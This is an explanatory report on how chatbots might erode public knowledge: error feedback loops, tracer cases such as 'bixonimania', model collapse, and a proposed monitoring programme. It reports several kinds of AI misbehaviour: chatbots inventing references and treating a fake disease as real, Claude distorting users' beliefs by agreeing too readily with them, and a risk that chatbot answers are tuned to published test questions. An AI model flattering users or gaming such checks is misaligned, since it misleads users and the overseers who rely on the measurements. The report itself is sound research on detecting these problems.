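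The questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow were mostly easy ones. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), an LLM sorted 54,600 questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before generative AI to 6.7% three years after its release. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which newer users accounted for most of the decline in activity, while experienced users stayed.

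A fall in the number of questions posted publicly may not be much of a loss to public knowledge. Repeating a beginner's question that someone answered in 2015 adds little, and a chatbot answers it faster. The harm would come when people stop publicly asking questions nobody has answered before, such as how to fix a fault in new software. If a programmer solves that privately with a chatbot, the next person can't find the solution. A count of questions doesn't separate new problems from repeated ones.

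Some of the decline in forums also began too early for chatbots to have caused it. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) studied Ethereum Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow's sister site for programmers who work with the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The share of answered questions that were resolved fell by 19.4 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, and by only another 5 by 2025. The site's most experienced users wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 and 10.9% in 2022, so most of them had stopped answering before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Chatbots may explain much of the later drop in questions, from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours over the same period.

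## Do chatbot errors feed back into later sources and models?

A false statement from a chatbot can end up in the sources that other people and chatbots use. This takes four steps:

1. A chatbot gives a false statement, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist.
2. Somebody puts the statement in a document.
3. A search engine or database adds the document to its index.
4. A person or a chatbot finds the document and repeats the statement, or a developer uses the document to train a new model.

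A chatbot that searches the web can pick up an error within days and may stop repeating it once someone corrects the page. An error that a model learned in training takes months to appear and may last until the developer replaces the model. Each of the best-documented cases covers only part of the loop from chatbot error to later source and back to a chatbot.

### Invented works in Google Scholar

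Google Scholar has entries for some works found only in other papers' reference lists. These entries are useful for old books that nobody has put online, but an invented work can get one in the same way. Zhao and colleagues measured how often references led to such an entry but to no real publication. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

Someone who checks a false reference by searching for its title may therefore find an entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists. Auditors who treat a work as real if several papers have cited it, as Zhao and colleagues did, will also miss more fabricated citations as more papers cite the same invented works.

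The entries are good evidence for the first three steps but weaker evidence for the fourth, because they don't show whether authors copied a reference or chatbots generated it again. Zhao and colleagues expect copying to add to the problem, because authors build on earlier reference lists and developers train LLMs on the same open-access papers. To test for copying, researchers could check whether later papers also repeat the typing errors or neighbouring references of earlier ones.

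### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A tracer error is a distinctive false statement with a known origin, whose spread researchers can follow from source to source. One of the best known is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a since-retracted paper and flagged it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for criticising papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then found it in several other papers, most of which had authors from Iran. He suggested that software had misread a two-column article from 1959.

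By February 2025, a Google Scholar search found nearly two dozen articles with the phrase. The senior author of one, published in 2024, was an Elsevier editor, and Elsevier told Retraction Watch that it was content with the wording.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to AI training data and called it a "digital fossil". Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* reports that the phrase also appeared in output from Claude 3.5, possibly because many companies train on the same free data. Removing the phrase from that data is awkward because deleting every page that contains it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, as Snoswell and colleagues point out in The Conversation.

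The phrase appeared in a published paper before ChatGPT's release, so it did not begin as a chatbot's error. The case shows that a mistake in human documents can reach several models. Some later authors may have got the phrase from a chatbot or copied it from earlier papers.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a condition called "bixonimania" as a tracer. It supposedly gave people sore eyes and dark eyelids after too much blue light from screens. The team described it in two blog posts and two preprints, and left plenty of clues that it was fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", one paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The abstract of *Bixonimania* (2024) gave the wavelength of its blue light as 500–700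 nanometres, which is green to red.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 2024 | The team publishes the first blog post |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* describes the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

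Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about eyelid discolouration. Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only symptoms, the chatbot suggested more common explanations, such as allergies, before bixonimania.

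She designed the experiment to show how training data reach a model. But the first answers came within weeks of the first blog post. That is very little time to train and release a new model, so the chatbots probably found the disease through web search.

The *Cureus* paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), was a study of 250 real patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence presented bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. The paper would then have fed the error back into chatbots' answers, but the interview includes no comparison of their answers before and after it appeared. It is also unclear whether Banchhor and colleagues learned of the disease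 from a chatbot.

Fake diseases can get into journals without any reported help from chatbots. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man whose heart was in his abdomen, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*. The case report had plagiarised an April Fools' joke from 2015. No other paper had cited the case report.

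### What tracers can measure

Tracers are good for measuring how quickly an error spreads, which kinds of source it reaches and how long it lasts. They could therefore help to estimate the correction rate *c* in the earlier equation for the stock of errors. The second preprint, whose invented lead author is Izgubljenovic, stayed up for 704 days before the server withdrew it, and the *Cureus* paper lasted 488 days. If their average of 596 days were typical of false statements in published papers, people would correct about 1/596, or 0.17%, of the stock each day. Two documents are far too few for a real estimate, but researchers could apply the same calculation to a larger set.

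Distinctive errors used as tracers may not spread in the same way as ordinary ones. Someone who searched for "bixonimania" in early 2024 would have found almost nothing except the planted pages, whereas thousands of pages give the correct date for a famous battle. Tracers could therefore lead researchers to overestimate how easily chatbots pick up errors. They could also make errors seem easier to correct than they are, because people are more likely to notice a strange word than a slightly wrong date. Once a tracer becomes famous, a simple count of pages that mention it will also include those that debunk it.

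Researchers could plant more ordinary errors, but those would be more likely to mislead someone. A safer option is to follow errors that chatbots have already made. For example, a team could collect several hundred invented references soon after they first appear in papers and search for each one every month. This would show how many spread, and it would not add any false statements to the record.

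### Training models on their own output

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", a decline that can occur when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, explains that rare material disappears first, and later the output settles into a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data. In one example, a small language model had to continue a passage about the builders of English church towers. The first version produced muddled text about churches, and by the ninth the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

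Rare material can disappear by chance alone. Suppose only one text in a collection of 100 makes a certain claim. A model writes 100 new texts, each repeating the claim of a randomly chosen old one, and these replace the old ones. The rare claim has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of disappearing in the first round. Once it disappears it can't come back, and the chance that it is gone after ten rounds is about 84%.

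In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens if developers add new data to the old instead of replacing it. In the example, the original text with the rare claim would then always remain, and each round would change the collection less than the one before. The table shows the average share of the original variety left in each of the two cases, where variety is the chance that two randomly chosen texts make different claims.

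| Rounds | New texts replace old ones | New texts are added to old ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.4% |

A follow-up, *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse*, found that adding new data while keeping the old prevented collapse in three more settings, including the fine-tuning of language models. It argues that this is the realistic case, because most of the old web stays online when new pages appear.

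Other researchers are less confident. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted even when the training data mixed real and synthetic text, and another that argues that adding data only delays it. *When Models Don’t Collapse* helps explain the disagreement. It proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But it gives examples where those assumptions fail and models collapse very quickly, even though the original data are still there. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data the developer keeps and how the size of the training set changes.

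To judge the risk, outside researchers would need to know how much human-written text goes into each new model, which many developers don't disclose. The AI-written share of the web is a poor substitute, because developers select and filter their training text. Newer models have generally become more accurate, and most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested gave a wider range of claims over time. This is good evidence that a general collapse has not begun, though losses in obscure subjects could have gone unnoticed.

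Avoiding model collapse does not remove errors either. In the example, adding new texts to old ones would preserve a rare false claim just as well as a rare true one.

Chatbots' answers can also become less varied without any new training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this by having models retrieve documents that contain their own earlier answers. It warns that the same could happen through human writers. If a journalist asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and writes an article around its list, a later chatbot may retrieve the article and repeat the list. An AI-text detector would not flag the article, because a person wrote it. Journalists who all rely on Google's top results can cause a similar narrowing, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

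### When people rely on the cheaper source

Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" for a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. In his model, knowledge has a centre of common ideas and "tails" of rare ones. People can pay full price to learn from the whole range or pay less for an AI source that favours the centre. What they learn shapes public beliefs. With the model's default settings, a 20% discount on AI leaves those beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount.

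In the model, the decline is not inevitable, because people who realise that rare knowledge is valuable may spend extra time or money to find it. The outcome depends on how much time or money AI saves and how well people can judge what they are missing. Researchers could measure the savings, and could test people's judgement by giving them questions that chatbots answer incompletely and recording how many look elsewhere.

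Peterson chose the settings behind the factor of 2.3 and assumed that AI leaves out the tails, so the figure is not a forecast. Real AI tools don't always leave out the tails. In Kusumegi and colleagues' study, Bing users chose slightly less-cited papers after Microsoft added an LLM to the search engine.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people's willingness to look elsewhere also matters. The simulations start from Rogers' paradox: copying other people takes little effort, but it may leave a population no better off on average, because copiers discover nothing new and what they copy goes out of date. The paradox remained when an AI system that learned from the population's average was added, but disappeared when people could work things out for themselves after a copied answer failed, so the quantity to measure here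 is how often people do that.

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) simulates people, LLMs and a shared archive such as Wikipedia together. A moderate amount of AI text did no lasting damage as long as people also studied for themselves. When AI text dominated the archive or people relied too heavily on LLMs, human skill collapsed, then the archive got worse, and eventually the LLMs did too. Stricter checks on new material prevented most of these collapses. The paper calibrates its simulation with Wikipedia data, but the collapses were only simulated.

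### When good advice discourages learning

Even accurate AI advice could reduce public knowledge, according to *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In the paper's model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about that patient and also adds a little to the general knowledge that all doctors share, but is rewarded only for treating the patient well. If an AI system already gives good advice about that patient, the doctor has less reason to study the case, and other doctors lose what that study would have added to general knowledge.

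General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let *X* be the current stock of general knowledge, *E* the total effort people put into learning, *b* the amount that each unit of effort adds to the stock, and *s* the speed at which the world changes. The next generation's stock is then:

next *X* = 1 / (1/(*X* + *bE*) + *s*)

In the model, a stock *X* that is close to zero can recover if the elasticity of effort, *ε*, is below 4, but keeps shrinking if *ε* is above 4. An elasticity of 2 means that people reduce their effort by about 2% when the reward for it falls by 1%. When *X* is close to zero, people's effort is proportional to *X* raised to the power *ε*/2, while the effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to *X*². If *X* halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With *ε* = 2, people's effort falls only to a half, so the stock can recover. With *ε* = 6,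 it falls to an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

Below that line, more accurate AI advice reduces general knowledge, but not beyond recovery. Above it, a society with plenty of general knowledge can keep it, but one that falls below a tipping point loses it all. If the advice becomes accurate enough, every society ends up with none. The best level of accuracy is therefore in the middle, and Acemoglu and colleagues examine a policy of deliberately making AI advice less precise. Better sharing of what people learn always helps.

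The total loss of knowledge in the basic model depends on the strong assumptions that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge and that only people produce general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge too, the worst outcome was a low stock of it instead of none. They give proof checking as an example of where AI can do this, and the AI proofs of 2026 have since made the basic model a poor description of mathematics. The basic model may better fit fields where checking a new claim is slow and expensive.

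The model also assumes that people within a generation are identical and that generations don't overlap. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that including older people who pass on what they know would change the model's stability results. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accepts that the mechanism is possible but considers a catastrophe far from certain. Kallel also considers the evidence, including the fall in questions on Stack Overflow, only partial.

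How often an AI system updates could also matter. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a system that pools what people know. If it updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across different settings. Slower updating can help, and so can separate systems for particular topics. Developers could publish how often they update their models and where the new data come from.

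The elasticity of effort is harder to measure, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate it. Researchers could pay people for correct answers on a test taken without AI, randomly vary the payment, and record how long they study. If people studied about 20% less when the payment fell by 10%, the elasticity would be about 2, well below the dividing line. If they studied about 40% less, it would be about 5, and the trap would be possible. People might respond differently over a career than in a short experiment, so researchers would need to repeat the test over several years.

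## What would a standing monitoring programme have to include?

Most of the evidence on slow damage to public knowledge comes from one-off studies by separate teams using different methods, so the results don't show a trend. Public health agencies deal with a similar problem by measuring the same thing in the same way for years. In flu surveillance, a network of clinics reports cases every week, and officials compare the number with the normal level for that time of year. In drug safety, doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and regulators look for unusual patterns to study further. A programme for monitoring public knowledge could use both approaches.

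### Which parts already exist?

| Part | Purpose | What exists in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Archives from before 2022 | To provide a baseline | Common Crawl, PubMed Central and other large collections |
| Indicators chosen in advance | To give comparable figures every year | One-off audits of citations, mistakes and web text, using different methods |
| Repeated tests without AI | To show what people know and can do by themselves | PISA for 15-year-olds, but apparently no suitable panel of adults |
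| A public record of chatbots' answers | To connect errors with chatbots | Short projects, such as Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions |
| An alarm rule | To decide when a change needs investigating | Apparently none for public knowledge |

Text archives can be rechecked with better tools, just as medical laboratories retest old blood samples when a better method appears. Whenever the programme replaces its citation checker or AI-text detector, it should run the new one on the old papers and pages too. Otherwise, a better detector will look like a rise in whatever it detects. Archives of newer text would be more useful if they showed who or what had written each page. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, recommend technical systems for tracking where information comes from. They warn of "epistemic drift" caused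 by poorly aligned AI agents, but they propose a framework and do not measure the drift.

The record of answers is the most urgent part, because companies withdraw old models and nobody can query them afterwards. A team could put 1,000 fixed questions to ten chatbots every week and save each reply with its date, model version, settings and cited pages. The 520,000 replies a year would cost about $10,000, assuming two cents each. The record would also give researchers the past answers they need for a knowledge panel.

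A standing monitoring programme needs separate indicators for error uptake (e.g. the rate of unsupported citations), displaced effort (e.g. scores on closed-book exams) and narrowing (e.g. the epistemic diversity of what people read). Some indicators, such as the share of people who reject a common myth, should be able to show a benefit.

### When should an alarm go off?

Suppose the programme has 20 indicators and measures each four times a year. If it raises an alarm whenever a reading is so bad that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, it will have about four false alarms a year even if nothing has changed. Requiring a reading three standard errors worse than the baseline would cut this to about one false alarm in nine years, but a slow decline would take a long time to reach that threshold.

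Disease surveillance teams sometimes use a running total instead, called a CUSUM (cumulative sum):

new total = max(0, old total + *x* − 0.5)

Here *x* is how much worse the latest reading is than the baseline, in standard errors. Subtracting 0.5 keeps small random differences from building up, and the alarm goes off when the total passes 5. If an indicator worsens by 0.25 standard errors every quarter, the running total triggers the alarm after eight quarters, ignoring random variation, while a single reading takes twelve to reach three standard errors. The running total also gives slightly fewer false alarms, about one in 930 readings compared with one in 740 for the single-reading rule, if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

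These rates depend on an accurate baseline. If every baseline were half a standard error too favourable, the 20 running totals would produce about two false alarms a year. The baseline must also include earlier trends. PISA reading scores had been falling since about 2012, so a flat baseline would have set off an alarm even without chatbots.

An alarm would show only that something had changed, and researchers would still need a causal study to find out whether chatbots were responsible.

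### What can chat logs show?

Companies that run chatbots can see what people ask and the answers they get, which no outside survey can match. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published analysis of this kind, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to judgements or actions at odds with their own values. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The team then studied summaries of groups of similar conversations, which protected users' privacy. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.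 In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Claude's replies more often caused the problem by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought than by inventing facts, which was rare.

The severe rate leaves out many of the small errors that could add up to slow damage, because Sharma and colleagues class failing to correct a mistaken statistic as mild. They also don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, which excludes much of the effort that chatbots displace. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so some cases rated severe may have been moderate. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

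A chat log also ends when the conversation does. The team analysed each conversation separately, so it couldn't tell whether a user later dropped a false belief. No log can show what the user would have done without a chatbot.

Even a trend was hard to measure, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. The team therefore used over 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Harm may have increased, but different kinds of users may also have been giving ratings, or better models may have led to fewer complaints about simple failures. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 1,000 rated conversations, and another 500 are complaints about simple failures. If those complaints halve, the flagged share rises from 2% to 2.7% even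 though no more conversations are harmful.

Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so satisfaction scores would be a poor warning signal. Companies would do better to run a fixed classifier every week and keep only the totals, which would create a long record without storing private chats. They could also count how many people had received a particular wrong answer from the public record.

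### Companies that test their own products

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a system for following the same students over time. OpenAI developed it with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. The suite scores moments in students' chats when they are learning and tracks changes in their persistence and study habits. Students also take established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking before, during and after they have access, and schools can add exam marks. The students take the ability tests through ChatGPT, so a monitoring programme would still need supervised exams.

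The main trial is in Estonia, where nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 are due to take part. It is part of a national programme that gives schools a version of ChatGPT designed to guide students instead of giving them answers. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that Estonia had to change the law in December 2025 before schools could use AI applications in lessons, partly because of rules on children's data. The trial combines chat logs with standardised tests. Its findings are due by the end of 2026, but none seem to have appeared yet. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial chatbots, so the trial will probably reveal more about this application than about chatbots in general.

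Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is reasonably sceptical of a company that invents a new way to measure whether its product works. But OpenAI is right that one exam can't show much about lasting effects, and it did publish a mixed result. In its trial with more than 300 college students, access to ChatGPT's study mode raised microeconomics scores by about 15% compared with a group without AI, but made no clear difference in neuroscience. The bigger problem is that OpenAI planned to release its measurement suite only after validating it, so outsiders can't yet check what it measures. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) also pointed out that no long-term results had been published.

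Google also tests its own products. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes an eight-week trial of Gemini with 1,763 pupils.

Independence can be a matter of degree. AI Leap calls a risk analysis by the University of Tartu's ethics centre independent. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026) reports that AI Leap's own foundation commissioned it, and the same university is helping to run the trial. The analysis did name 12 risks, including data protection and unreliable assessment, so the arrangement did not prevent criticism. A permanent monitoring programme should still have funding that doesn't depend on the people it checks.

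### Can outside researchers get the data?

A programme meant to last for decades needs a legal right to data, because companies can withdraw access that they give voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later.

Article 40(12) of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers, including those at non-profit groups, a right to publicly accessible data on the largest platforms and search engines (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine and must comply with the DSA's rules for such services by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox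 under Digital Services Act*). This right might help a team that wants to record ChatGPT's answers automatically.

Under Article 40(4), only vetted researchers can get access to internal data. According to the European Commission (2025), they must belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" or the measures against it, and publish their results free of charge. Slow damage to public knowledge is not a named risk, so applicants would have to link it to one that is, such as harm to media pluralism or civic discourse.

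It's also unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine leave open whether ordinary chats count. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that the DSA has no separate category for AI platforms. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the DSA doesn't define "data" either, and platforms tend to interpret the word as aggregated, predefined datasets. Aggregated data could show how often students use ChatGPT for homework, but not whether those students later did worse in exams.

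Access has been slow so far. In a survey by the Irish regulator, which handles most of these companies, 103 researchers planned about 602 requests in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, made on the first possible day, 28 October 2025. The regulator rejected the application in February for failing five of the seven criteria, although two team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The regulator had still not used its power to request data for researchers when another law firm, Matheson, summarised the rules sometime after February in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. In May, officials were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for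 vetted researchers* (2026).

The closest precedent for chatbots is the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's request for Google's data on how AI summaries affect visits to other websites. OpenAI will have to assess its own risks and pay for outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes other companies' yearly reports as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. These reports would be more useful for monitoring if each company had to give the same figures every year.

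### Why incident registers miss trends

An incident register collects reports of harm involving AI. It works well for cases like the Birmingham police report, which has a date, a place and an identifiable mistake, but a gradual loss has none of these until somebody measures it.

The OECD's *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance*, an entry in its online monitor of AI incidents, lists the exam losses in the Chinese county as an incident, but only because a study had already reported them. By then, the losses had been building up for more than two years. The entry's AI-generated explanation also says that AI use "directly leads" to the decline, without mentioning that the researchers had to estimate the effect from students' own reports of when they started using AI.

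Counting entries would not reveal a trend either. A loss affecting thousands of students counts as one incident, and the total can rise just because journalists write more about AI. Drug regulators have similar trouble detecting side effects that look like common illnesses. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common in older patients, so individual cases did not point to the drug. The maker withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a randomised trial showed the increased risk.

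### Indicators that become targets

If a company corrects its chatbot's answers only to the programme's published questions, the results will show progress that most users don't get. The programme could keep half of the questions secret and compare the two halves. If accuracy rose from 80% to 95% on the published questions but only to 85% on the secret ones, about two-thirds of the apparent gain would be specific to the published questions. The company still receives the secret questions when researchers put them to its chatbot, so the researchers would need to use ordinary accounts and replace some questions regularly.

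OpenAI also intends to use its measurement suite to improve its models. That could help students, but if developers train a model to score well with the suite's automatic graders, a higher score will no longer be good evidence of learning. The monitoring programme would then need to check for the same gain on separate exams.

### Who should run it, and who should pay?

Testing people would cost the most. In-person interviews with 2,000 people a year, at an assumed $200 each, would cost $400,000, nearly 40 times as much as the record of answers. National statistics offices are well suited to this work because they already run long surveys and protect personal data. A university or fact-checking group could keep the record of answers. A separate panel, with no stake in AI companies or in a government's AI strategy, should apply the alarm rule. AI companies could pay through a compulsory levy,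 much as drug companies pay fees to regulators, but they should have no say over the questions.

### Is it too early?

A sceptic could argue that researchers don't yet know what to monitor. A programme designed in 2023 might have concentrated on fabricated references, which some newer models rarely produce, and neglected displaced effort. An official graph showing test scores falling as chatbot use rises could also persuade people that chatbots caused the decline, and a government might restrict a useful tool because of a false alarm.

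These are good reasons to delay public alarms, but not to delay collecting data. Nobody can record what a chatbot tells people once it has been withdrawn, or test adults as they are now after another five years of chatbot use. For the first two or three years, the programme could publish its data without judging whether they show harm, while researchers learned how much each indicator normally varies. They would then set the rule for raising an alarm before seeing any later data. They could add new indicators over time, as long as they kept measuring the old ones. If several years of precise measurements showed no harm, the programme could test people less often and spend less.
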